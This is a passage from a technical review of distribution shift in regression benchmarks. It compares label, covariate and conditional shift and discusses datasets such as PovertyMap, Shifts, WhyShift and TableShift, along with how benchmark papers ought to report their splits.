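E_test[Y|x] = E_train[Y b(Y) | x] / E_train[b(Y) | x]

The factor a(x) cancels, so correcting a model's predictions requires only b.

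### What remains unknown without test labels

How much one can learn about b depends on the available test data. Suppose first that someone has the test inputs and the test targets but doesn't know which belongs with which. The reversed slope Y = 3 − X + noise fits both marginals of the label-shift test set, but the assumption of factorizable shift rules it out because its density ratio contains a term in xy. Tasche gives a procedure that alternates between the two marginal equations, solving one for a and the other for b, but doesn't prove that it converges for continuous targets.

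Test inputs alone do not determine the regression function under factorizable shift. Suppose the test inputs again follow N(1, 1). A label shift can change the best predictor to x + β for any β, and a covariate shift can then move the inputs to N(1, 1) without changing that predictor. Every line x + β is therefore equally consistent with the test inputs. Covariate shift alone gives β = 0, and label shift alone gives β = 1.

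Tasche therefore adds the condition that b(y) equals q(y) / p(y), which holds for pure label shift and for some combined shifts. One can then estimate b by repeating three steps, starting from a guess such as b(y) = 1:

1. Calculate the ratio of input densities that the current b implies, E_train[b(Y) | x].
2. Divide the actual ratio of input densities by the implied one.
3. Multiply b(y) by the average of this quotient over the training inputs that occur with y.

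This generalises the maximum-likelihood method that Saerens and colleagues used for class proportions in 2002. Under mild conditions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual input distribution and the implied one never increases from one step to the next. In the running example of label shift, the estimated mean of the test targets goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5 and 1.75, and approaches the true value of 2. The first step gives the answer for covariate shift, because a covariate shift changes the target distribution by the average input ratio at each y.

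The procedure can still give different answers from different starting points. In Tasche's example, the training targets follow a standard normal distribution and the only input has two possible values. One value makes up about 16 per cent of the training data and 40 per cent of the test data. Starting from three different normal distributions for the test targets, the procedure matched the 40 per cent share almost perfectly each time, but it ended with three clearly different target distributions, none of which was the one that covariate shift implies.

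As with the two-reading fuel gauge, two input shares can't determine a whole distribution of targets. Tasche suggests starting from the training distribution, which is a reasonable default but not evidence that the resulting estimate is right.

However, test inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. In the running example, X has a variance of ½ at every value of Y, so no label shift can produce test inputs with a variance of ¼. A covariate shift can produce any input distribution that overlaps with the training data, so if label shift alone doesn't fit, adding a covariate shift can match the test inputs exactly. Because the added shift affects only a(x), it doesn't change the predictions, so an exact match doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

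## Benchmarks drawn from real domains, and what moved in them

Some benchmarks use a shift that already exists in the world. Researchers collect data from several domains, such as countries, periods or institutions, train a model on some of them and test it on the others. The model usually doesn't receive the domain as an input. The Air Quality split by date and the C-MAPSS split by fault type work this way. This design doesn't hold P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) fixed, so the inputs, the targets and the relation between them can all change. The test is realistic, but researchers have to work out afterwards which of these changed.

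### Wealth from satellite images

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets of this kind. Only PovertyMap has a single real number as its target, an index of asset wealth from household surveys. Its inputs are satellite images of 19,669 villages in 23 African countries, including a channel for light at night. Surveys are expensive, so the practical aim is to estimate wealth in countries that lack them.

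Koh and colleagues divided the countries in five ways and averaged the results. Each time, they trained on about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries, used 4 or 5 others to choose the model, and tested on another 4 or 5. They also held out some images from the training countries. Their measure was the Pearson correlation r between predicted and actual wealth, both for all villages and for urban or rural villages alone, whichever was lower:

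| Villages | Known countries | New countries |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.57 | 0.45 |

To check whether the new countries were simply harder to predict, Koh and colleagues trained another model on the same number of images drawn from all the countries. Its correlation in the test countries was 0.83 overall and 0.60 in rural areas, where the original model's was 0.46. So most of the gap comes from leaving the test countries out of training. However, some of the benefit of training on a country may come from memorising particular places, because nearby villages tend to be similarly wealthy and images of them can overlap.

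Average wealth ranges from −0.4 to +0.8 across countries, so P(Y) changed. Crops and climate also differ, which changes the images. The relation between images and wealth may have changed too. A metal roof indicates a wealthier household in Kenya and Uganda, but Koh and colleagues suggest it could indicate a poorer one elsewhere. They did not measure how much each of these changes contributed to the gap.

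The choice of metric matters because adding a constant to every prediction leaves r unchanged. In the running example of label shift, the old predictor is 1 too low everywhere, yet its correlation with the targets is the same as the best predictor's. The spread of the targets also affects r. When label shift reduces the variance of the targets from 2 to 0.5, the old predictor's squared error improves, but r falls from 0.71 to 0.45. This effect of spread probably explains part of the difference between the two rows of the table, since wealth varies less within urban or rural areas than across both.

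Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to help models generalise to new domains, and none beat ordinary training in the new countries. *PGrad* (2023) later reported the highest correlation among the methods it compared. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added 261,396 images from the same 23 countries, but without wealth data, so they show how P(X) differs between countries but not how P(Y|X) does. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) still found a gap between known and new countries: a standard network trained on one of the five divisions had a correlation of 0.87 in known countries and 0.83 in ten new ones.

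### Forecasting temperature

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) uses weather data from the Russian company Yandex. The task is to predict air temperature from 123 variables, including the temperature forecasts of existing weather models. The training data cover September 2018 to early April 2019 in tropical, dry and mild climates, and the shifted test data cover mid-May to early July 2019 in snowy and polar climates. A single model, itself an ensemble of decision trees, had a root-mean-square error of 1.60 °C on ordinary test data and 2.60 °C on shifted data. Averaging ten such models reduced these errors to 1.52 and 2.37 °C.

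The test locations have colder climates, but the test temperatures are higher on average, so P(Y) changed. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the temperatures are higher because most of the training data come from the northern winter and most of the shifted data from the northern summer. Label shift alone probably explains little of the extra error, because the inputs predict temperature well. Suppose that training temperatures have a standard deviation of 10 °C, that test temperatures average 10 °C higher with the same spread, and that P(X|Y) is fixed. With normal noise of 1.6 °C, the best prediction at each input rises by only 0.26 °C, and the old model's error rises from 1.60 to 1.62 °C.

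The error more likely comes from unfamiliar inputs, a different relation between forecasts and temperatures in cold climates, or weather that is harder for any model to predict. Adding some data from the test climates and seasons to the training set, as Koh and colleagues did with countries, would show how much of the error comes from missing training data.

*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) compared the size of these models' errors with their predicted uncertainty. On its measure of the mismatch, where zero is perfect, the ensemble of ten scored 1.08 and a single model scored 3.55. The paper also proposed a new measure of uncertainty that scored much better than the existing ones. But the new measure's formula includes a squared error, and its scores for a single model are hard to explain unless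 the calculation used the true temperature, which is unknown when a forecast is made.

### A ship and its simulated twin

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added the task of predicting a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, its draft (how deep it sits in the water), the weather and the time since its last hull cleaning. The data come from sensors on one ship over four years and are split by wind speed and time. Marine growth on the hull and drifting sensors change the relation between these inputs and engine power over time. Wind speed is a proxy for unmeasured sea conditions.

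Malinin and colleagues also made a second version of the dataset with the same inputs and the same split, but with power values from a physics model. The change in P(X) is therefore the same in both versions. These are the root-mean-square errors of a neural network, in kilowatts:

| Power values | Ordinary test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1,296 | 1,985 |
| Simulated | 1,084 | 1,116 |

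The shift raised the error by 53 per cent with measured power and by 3 per cent with simulated power. In mean squared error, the simulated increase is about 3 per cent of the measured one. The new inputs alone therefore added little error when power followed the physics model, and most of the increase with measured power probably comes from things the inputs don't capture. Some of it could be extra noise, since unmeasured waves may affect power more in strong winds. The real relation could also be harder to extrapolate than the simulated one.

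On a third test set, a larger covariate shift did reduce accuracy. Malinin and colleagues drew each input independently and uniformly from its range, which produced rare combinations such as high speed in severe weather, and calculated the power with the same physics model. The network's error was 1,487 kW, compared with 1,213 kW for a symbolic model from DeepSea, the company that supplied the data. The symbolic model had the highest errors on the measured data, so the ranking of the models depends on which change is tested.

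*Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) reports that public access to the standard ship-power test set is restricted and uses the shifted development data instead. Different papers may therefore report scores for this task on different test data.

### Dividing up an increase in error

Few datasets have a simulated twin. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that needs only labelled examples from both sides. It compares the model's losses on inputs that are common in both training and test data:

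1. Train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. With equal numbers of each, let π(x) be the probability it gives to "test".
2. Weight each training example by π(x) and each test example by 1 − π(x). Both weighted samples then have the same input distribution, with density proportional to p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].
3. Calculate the model's average loss on the training distribution without weights (A) and with weights (B), and on the test distribution with weights (C) and without (D). Use examples that did not go into fitting the model.
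4. Divide the increase into three parts: D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C).

The inputs have the same distribution in B and C, so C − B measures the effect of the change in P(Y|X). B − A and D − C measure the effect of the change in P(X). B − A is large if the shared inputs are harder than the average training input, and D − C is large if the model does badly on inputs that are rare or absent in training. The weights cannot exceed 1, unlike a density ratio.

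Cai and colleagues tested this on a classification task, predicting from census data whether a person has a job. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Training data; test data | Harder shared inputs | Changed relation | Inputs rare in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia; Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25; all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Mostly people up to 25; all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

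In the first case, education was deliberately left out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, so people with the same inputs have a different chance of having a job in each state. Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia raised accuracy in Maryland from 61 to 70 per cent. In the third case, reweighting the training data raised accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent.

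The zero in the second case applies only to people up to 25. The training data include nobody older, so the method can't compare the relation for older people and counts their whole effect as a change in P(X). If the training and test data share no inputs, the decomposition is invalid. PovertyMap could have this problem too, if each image reveals its country.

Cai and colleagues also examined a land-use classifier trained to make its internal features look alike in training and test images. Compared with ordinary training, this cut the loss due to changed features from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points, but raised the loss due to a changed relation between features and label from zero to 5.3. The features probably lost information about land use, which can turn a covariate shift into a change in P(Y|X).

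*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* (2026), a study of consumer panels simulated by language models, uses the same sum to explain a change in the targets themselves, replacing the loss with the mean of Y at each x. For the estate agent, this would divide a fall in the average price into a part due to smaller homes and a part due to lower prices for homes of the same size.

### How often the relation changed

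Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used this decomposition to build WhyShift, a benchmark of seven shifts in tabular data. They compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. All seven tasks are classification:

| What the model predicts | Training; test | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California; Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
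| Change of address | Mississippi; Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | New York; Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska; Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California; Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010; 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income of at least $50,000 | Mostly younger; mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

Income and ride time are numbers, but the thresholds turn them into categories. If a ride in Bogotá takes 60 minutes instead of the expected 40, the classification is still correct, but a regression would be off by 20 minutes. The shares in the table therefore may not hold for regression on the same data.

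Liu and colleagues also looked at 169 pairs of training and test domains in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. They say in their introduction that a change in P(Y|X) was the main cause in 80 per cent of the pairs, but in their results that it accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2 per cent. Both figures cover only shifts that caused a large loss. A covariate shift does little damage to a flexible model with plenty of data, so this selection probably excludes many covariate shifts.

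They suspect that missing variables are the usual cause. When they added English proficiency to the inputs, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from about 72 to 80 per cent, while accuracy in California barely changed. Label shift alone probably would not produce this, because a variable that adds almost no information about income in California would then add almost none in Puerto Rico. Adding English proficiency did not significantly improve predictions for South Dakota.

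Accuracy in the training domain also predicted accuracy in the new domain poorly when the relation between inputs and outcome changed. Across configurations, accuracy in California explained only 19 per cent of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico, compared with 84 per cent for the shift from younger to older people.

Liu and colleagues say that existing benchmarks focus only on covariate shift. On five standard tabular tasks, they trained a model on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. The model made only slightly more errors than the best model for the smallest group. This result supports their claim where benchmarks compare demographic groups, but the ship-power task is a clear exception to the claim.

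### Changes in P(Y) and lost accuracy

All 15 tasks in TableShift are also classification tasks, because Gardner and colleagues excluded regression. Models tended to lose more accuracy on tasks where P(Y) changed more; the paper gives the correlation as 0.71 in the text and 0.70 in a figure caption. Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between lost accuracy and their measures of covariate shift or concept shift.

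The correlation depends heavily on a few tasks. The best tree-based models lost 11 to 34 percentage points of accuracy on the four tasks with the largest changes in P(Y), and 1 to 6 points on the other 11. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant change in accuracy, so the benchmark can't show how often P(Y) changes without reducing accuracy.

Covariate shift and conditional shift can also change P(Y), so the correlation is not evidence of label shift in the strict sense. For example, one of the four tasks is to predict whether people will repay a loan, and its data are split by a third party's estimate of risk. If the model receives that estimate as an input, the split is a covariate shift, but it will still change the share of people who repay. Accuracy also depends directly on the class proportions. If the share of "no" answers falls from 90 to 60 per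 cent, the accuracy of a model that always predicts "no" falls by the same amount.

Methods designed for label shift didn't close the gaps and often lowered accuracy both in and out of distribution. This isn't strong evidence against label shift as their cause either, because Gardner and colleagues gave the methods no test data, not even unlabeled data, so none could estimate the new class proportions.

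The results of TableShift and WhyShift are compatible, although they seem to differ on the main cause of lost accuracy. Label shift usually changes both P(Y) and P(Y|X), and conditional shift can also change both. The same shift could therefore appear as a change in P(Y) in one analysis and as a change in P(Y|X) in the other.

### Measuring a shift without overlap

The method in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* works for regression and doesn't require overlap. It pairs each training input with nearby test inputs instead of identical ones:

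1. Match the training inputs to the test inputs so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. This is called optimal transport. A small penalty spreads each match over several neighbours and makes the solution unique.
2. Measure covariate shift by the average distance between matched inputs.
3. Measure concept shift by the average difference between the targets of matched examples.

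With many input variables, even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. The method estimates this spurious distance by splitting each sample in half and measuring the distance between the halves, then corrects the measured covariate shift for it.

Noise in the targets inflates the measure of concept shift. In the running example, two targets with the same x differ by about 1.13 on average, so the estimate approaches 1.13 even if nothing has shifted. For the conditional shift, where the true value is 2, the estimate approaches 2.10. The paper proves that there is no bias if the targets have no noise. With noise, the bias is never negative and is at most the sum of the root-mean-square errors of the best possible predictors on the two distributions, which is 2 in this example.

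Even without this bias, the measure differs from the usual meaning of concept shift. With a negligible penalty, the exact values for the three test sets are:

| Test set | Measured covariate shift | Measured concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 2 | 2 |
| Label shift | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional shift | 0 | 2 |

The covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, but its measured concept shift is 2 because the method compares targets at different inputs. In general, the measured concept shift is at least the transport distance between the training and test targets, because the matched pairs also give one way to transport the training targets to the test targets. Any covariate shift that changes P(Y) therefore has a positive measured concept shift.

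The paper applied the method to a regression on about 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families, where the target is the temperature at which an enzyme changes state. It concluded that models fail on new families because P(Y|X) changes greatly between families. But the method would also give a large value if the families differed only in their typical temperatures, or if the measurements were noisy.

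### Separating label shift from conditional shift

Cai and colleagues' decomposition compares losses at the same inputs, so it avoids this problem. But it counts the change in P(Y|X) that comes from label shift in the same way as a change in the underlying relation. Cai and colleagues mention that one can condition on Y instead of X. The increase then splits into a part due to P(Y) and a part due to P(X|Y). These are the results for the predictor f(x) = x in the running example, with the two parts for each marginal added together:

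| Test set | Increase in error | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label shift | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional shift | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Conditioning on X attributes the whole increase in error to P(Y|X) for both label shift and conditional shift. Conditioning on Y distinguishes them, because the P(X|Y) part is zero for label shift and 2 for conditional shift. A part can be zero even if its distribution changed. In the covariate-shift row, P(X|Y) changed, but the effects on the error cancel out.

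A more direct check is to compare inputs with the same target. In PovertyMap, one could take villages of similar wealth and train a classifier to tell images of known countries from images of new ones. If it does no better than chance at every level of wealth, the data are consistent with label shift. If it can tell them apart by features such as roofs or crops, P(X|Y) has changed.

Another check is to weight the training data by the actual ratio of test targets to training targets, refit the model and compare it with one trained on test data. In the running example, the weighted fit matches the best predictor under label shift but not under the other two shifts. Both checks require labelled test examples and target values that occur in both the training and test data. The second also requires enough labelled test data to train the comparison model.

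These checks can show that label shift alone doesn't explain the data, but they can't always show what happened instead. A label shift followed by a covariate shift can look exactly like a conditional shift, so telling them apart requires information about how the data arose. For homes, repeat sales would help, because higher mortgage rates change what a given flat sells for, while selecting different flats doesn't. On the ship, comparing the old power sensor with a newly calibrated one would show how much of the change came from sensor drift.

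## What benchmark designs control, and why

Critics disagree about what existing benchmarks leave out. Liu and colleagues say that benchmarks focus only on covariate shift. Garg and colleagues say that most popular benchmarks "exhibit little shift in the label distribution" and mainly change P(X|Y). Both groups are discussing classification and imply that a typical benchmark varies only one kind of shift.

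### Fourteen regression designs

The table below tests that claim on regression. Eleven of its rows are designs from the sections above, and a search for recent benchmarks added three more:

- Kolesnikov (2023), in *Wild-Tab*, used the weather and ship-power data from Shifts and Shifts 2.0 to compare ten training methods.
- *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?* (2026) introduced OpenRegShift, 16 pairs of training and test sets built from public data.
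- *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) simulated a regression in which the inputs and the responses can shift separately or together.

MatUQ, the benchmark from *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, includes the kinds of split that Omee and colleagues designed. The list mostly leaves out papers that try a new method on a split of their own. It is not a random sample, so the counts apply only to these designs, not to the whole field.

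| Benchmark | What decides the split | Relation held fixed | Other marginal | What the authors report | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawal and colleagues | A physical variable | Y given X, on five of seven datasets | Targets usually change | Nothing on how the targets move | Soft split only |
| Yuan and colleagues | Stiffness, or stiffness and energy | Y given X | Targets barely change in one set, clearly in another | Plots of inputs and targets | Little or none |
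| MOOD | Elements or crystal structure | Y given X | Targets uncontrolled | Average composition of some groups | None on the splitting feature |
| BOOM | Rarity of the property value | X given Y | Inputs change | A warning that inputs may shift | None |
| Gustafsson and colleagues, synthetic images | Target range | X given Y | Images change | Target ranges | Inside the training range |
| SHIFT15M | Number of likes | X given Y | Inputs probably change little | Distance between target distributions | Possible |
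| Yang and colleagues, ages | Frequency of each age | X given Y | Photographs change | Number of examples per age | At most ages |
| Sugiura and Mizoguchi | Host, energy or both | One per split | Energies less varied for new hosts | Range of energies | None on the splitting feature |
| MatUQ | Structure or property value | One in most splits | Uncontrolled | Number of clusters and samples | Varies |
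| Exponential tilt | An input, a response mode or both | Neither when combined | Set by the design | Size of each shift | Yes |
| PovertyMap | Country | Neither | Both change | Average wealth by country | Uncertain |
| Wild-Tab | Time, with climate or wind speed | Neither for real targets | Both change | Warmer test data, in Shifts | Partial |
| OpenRegShift | Time, place, domain or input cluster | Y given X in the cluster splits | Uncontrolled | Split definitions and sample sizes | Varies |
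| Gustafsson and colleagues, real images | Mostly place or source | Neither | Both can change | Descriptions of the sources | Uncertain |

Nine of the 14 designs hold one conditional distribution fixed in all or most of their splits. Seven of those nine select only on inputs or only on the target, and the other two select on each in separate splits. One of those two, by Sugiura and Mizoguchi, also has a combined split whose test set has both new hosts and extreme energies. A tenth design, the exponential-tilt simulation, includes settings where inputs and responses shift together. The other four use real domains and mostly hold nothing fixed. So the claim holds for most of these designs if it is about single splits, and for exactly half if it is about whole benchmarks.

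The claim is nearly always false if it means that only one marginal distribution changes. The clearest exception is the set that Yuan and colleagues call covariate shift, where the inputs change but the energies barely do.

Whether a split is called covariate shift or label shift also matters less than it seems to. In BOOM and the synthetic images, the inputs almost completely determine the targets, so a split on the target is also a covariate shift.

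Yuan and colleagues provide another example in a third dataset, which they call "sampling bias". They selected simulated blocks by how closely the total stiffness, V, matched the energy, Y, with both measured in standard deviations from their means. In the main training set, the chance of selection was proportional to

15^(−5|Y − V|)

so a block one standard deviation off the line Y = V was about 760,000 times less likely to be chosen than a block on it. The test sets had no such preference or favoured the opposite slope. This looks like a conditional shift, because the rule uses both input and target. But the stiffness map determines the energy, so the rule is really a function of the map alone, and P(Y|X) stays the same. The relation changes only for a model that reduces the map to its total stiffness.

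### The real-domain exception

Kolesnikov describes the shifts in Wild-Tab as "hybrid", meaning that the test data come from new sources and from a later time. The term describes a change of domain, and we can't tell from that which distribution changed. A new climate, for example, could change the inputs, the temperatures being predicted, or the relation between them.

The ship-power results show how hard this makes it to interpret an error. The table gives the mean absolute error of ordinary training, in kilowatts:

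| Power values | Validation, ordinary | Validation, shifted | Test, ordinary | Test, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 872 | 705 | 875 | 932 |
| Measured | 1,002 | 628 | 996 | 1,576 |

On the validation data, the models did better under the shift than without it. On the later test data they did worse, and much worse with measured power. The ship may have used less power in the shifted validation data, which would tend to make absolute errors smaller, or the relation may have changed later. The errors alone aren't enough to tell which. But they do show that shifted data isn't always harder to predict, and that errors on a shifted validation set can be poor predictors of errors on a shifted test set. None of the other nine methods clearly beat ordinary training.

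TabReD, a collection of industrial tables split by time, raises the same problem. *TabDivER* (2026) notes that similar rows in such data can have different labels as the relation between features and labels changes. This matters for methods that predict by looking up similar past examples, because the most similar ones may be out of date.

### Why most constructed benchmarks fix one relation

The simplest explanation for why benchmarks hold P(Y|X) fixed is that it takes no extra work, since any splitting rule that uses only the inputs preserves it. Lawal and colleagues give this as the reason their soft split is a covariate shift. For its cluster splits, OpenRegShift divides the inputs into five clusters and tests on a large one far from the others. *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?* states that "Target labels do not enter this construction."

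Holding a marginal distribution fixed as well is harder. In one recipe, Li and colleagues keep the share of data in each target bin fixed, but this changes P(X|Y) and usually P(Y|X).

Rebalancing the targets after a split on inputs can also change the relation between X and Y. In the covariate-shift test set of the running example, X follows N(2, 1), Y follows N(2, 2), and the old predictor x is still the best one. Suppose a researcher tries to remove the shift in Y, a side effect of the covariate shift, by resampling this test set until Y follows N(0, 2), as in training. Because the sampling now depends on Y, X follows N(1, 1) in the resampled set and the best predictor becomes x − 1. The old predictor's error rises from 1 to 2.

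Researchers also have a theoretical reason to study one shift at a time. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that if the training and test distributions can differ arbitrarily, the right prediction generally can't be identified without further assumptions. It then assumes covariate shift. Yi and colleagues instead build their prediction sets on the assumption that P(X|Y) is fixed. Researchers who want to test a guarantee naturally create the shift it assumes. For example, Lawal and colleagues say of weighted conformal prediction, "The soft rung is the setting that method is designed for".

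Later papers reuse such designs. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) follows Tibshirani and colleagues in simulating covariate shift on tabular data, but puts the shift between the data used to fit the model and the data used for calibration and testing. The calibration and test data then have the same distribution, so the usual coverage guarantee still applies and the shift mainly affects the width of the intervals. The paper also splits one image dataset by age, with ages 18 to 50 on one side and ages above 50 on the other. Because it uses both kinds of split but on different data, its results can't show which is harder.

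Reusing data is also much cheaper than collecting it. MatUQ gets 1,375 prediction tasks from six existing datasets. Twelve of OpenRegShift's 16 pairs come from one public repository, and Gustafsson and colleagues write that they "collect and modify 8 datasets from the literature". These papers don't give cost as their reason for isolating a shift, and reused data can also be split by date or place. But a researcher who has only a table of inputs and targets, with no record of where or when each row was collected, can only split it by the values of those inputs and targets.

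These designs also drew on image classification. Yuan and colleagues introduce covariate shift with examples such as Colored MNIST, in which "the same digit appears in different colors". Recolouring a digit doesn't change its label, so the images can change while the mix of labels stays the same. In regression, changing an input usually changes the target too. Older concrete is stronger, for example, and a faster hull meets more resistance. Yuan and colleagues had to find a range of stiffness over which the energy hardly changed. Their dataset shows the influence of image classification directly, but the molecular and materials benchmarks, which grew out of the search for new compounds, show less of it.

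The choice of what to vary also depends on the benchmark's intended use. Lawal and colleagues want to test conditions that an engineer might face, such as running a power plant in a heatwave, so they select on inputs. BOOM is meant to test whether models can "discover molecules with state-of-the-art properties", so Antoniuk and colleagues select on the property. Sugiura and Mizoguchi want to do both, and describe their energy split as simulating "the search for superior performance beyond current datasets".

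However, a split on the target only partly matches that search. A chemist screening candidates doesn't know which ones have extreme values, and needs the model to rank those above the ordinary ones. Error on a set of molecules known to be extreme doesn't measure how often the model mistakes ordinary molecules for extreme ones. A closer test would mix ordinary and extreme molecules and count how many of the model's top-ranked molecules were extreme.

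### The case for isolating one shift

When only one thing can have changed, a failure has fewer possible causes. Lawal and colleagues say their series of splits "separates what methods fail to do from what cannot be done". If a method with a coverage guarantee for covariate shift falls well short of that coverage on a soft split, the weights are wrong, the sample is too small or the method has been used incorrectly. If it falls short on PovertyMap, the assumptions behind the guarantee may not hold.

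A known rule also gives exact weights, even when the shift isn't a pure covariate shift in the model's inputs. On the soft split of Air Quality, weights calculated from the date, which the model doesn't receive, gave the intended 95 per cent coverage, with intervals averaging 18 per cent of the target's range. Weights estimated from the inputs gave 97 per cent coverage, with intervals averaging 22 per cent of the range. The estimated weights therefore made the intervals wider than necessary, which would have been impossible to establish without knowing the rule.

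### The case against it

A method can look robust because a benchmark never tests its weakness. On the cut-off splits of Lawal and colleagues, Gaussian processes had some of the highest average coverage. But on Air Quality, where the inputs stayed similar to the training data and the relation between inputs and target changed, they had the lowest, at 71 to 72 per cent, while the best method reached 92 per cent. Their intervals widen when the inputs are unlike the training data, but this helps little when only the relation has changed. Someone relying on a benchmark made entirely of extrapolation tasks could therefore choose Gaussian processes for data like Air Quality, where they do poorly.

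Garg and colleagues argue that this has already happened in classification, where methods developed on benchmarks with stable class proportions "tend to break when p(y) shifts". There is less direct evidence for regression because few benchmarks test both shifts on the same data.

The other objection is that error can have more than one cause even when a benchmark isolates one conditional. On Yacht, for example, the error probably comes from both unfamiliar speeds and unfamiliar resistances. This is a serious problem for anyone comparing covariate shift with label shift as sources of difficulty, but it matters less to an engineer who only wants to know how the model performs on faster boats.

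Testing each shift alone and then both together would answer much of this criticism. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* does so in six settings: no shift, a covariate shift, two response shifts and two combinations. Its density ratio is proportional to exp(au + bz), where u is an input and z marks which of two modes a response belongs to. The simulation makes the two shifts easy to tell apart because u and z are independent in training and a separate input carries information about z. The paper acknowledges that this makes a and b easier to estimate, and that matching the test inputs can't rule out an interaction between the two shifts.

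Real data would be harder to control, and the targets would need some noise. Without noise, the inputs fully determine the targets, so every label shift is also a covariate shift and a benchmark can't vary the two independently.

### What a benchmark paper would have to report

Most of the confusion comes from missing descriptions and not from bad splits. A paper could resolve much of it by reporting the following:

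1. **Every variable that the split uses, and whether the model receives it.** This decides whether a split on age or date is a covariate shift. The paper should also say if a model's errors influenced the split. For five of its datasets, MatUQ chooses the number of clusters in one type of split to make the average error as large as possible, so those errors partly reflect a search for hard tests.
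2. **How both marginals differ.** For targets, this means the mean, the spread and the share of test values outside the training range. Inputs need more than one summary number. In the sampling-bias data of Yuan and colleagues, the main training set and the unbiased test set differ by only 0.3 standard deviations on the first principal component, the direction in which the training inputs vary most, despite the extreme selection. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart could use all the inputs.
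3. **Overlap and effective sample size.** Under the soft split of Lawal and colleagues, the weighted method gave infinite intervals for at most 1 per cent of test inputs on the four datasets with an effective calibration sample above 120, but for most of Yacht's, where it was 7.
4. **How noisy the targets are.** Repeated measurements would show how much error a perfect model would make on extreme values, and whether covariate shift and label shift can be distinguished at all.
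5. **Errors by region.** Separate scores for test targets inside and outside the training range would show where the model fails. A second model trained on data from the test distribution would show how much of the error any model would make there.
6. **Results at several sizes of shift.** Lawal and colleagues used only one steepness for the soft split, and suggest varying it to show how performance changes as the shift grows.

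Benchmarks from real domains also need an estimate of how much P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) changed, made from labelled examples in both the training and test data. Gardner and colleagues come closest in TableShift, which measures changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X), but only for classification. Measuring the change in P(X|Y) as well would help readers distinguish label shift from a change in the relation between X and Y. Where the training and test inputs don't overlap, a benchmark's paper should say that the data can't show whether P(Y|X) changed.
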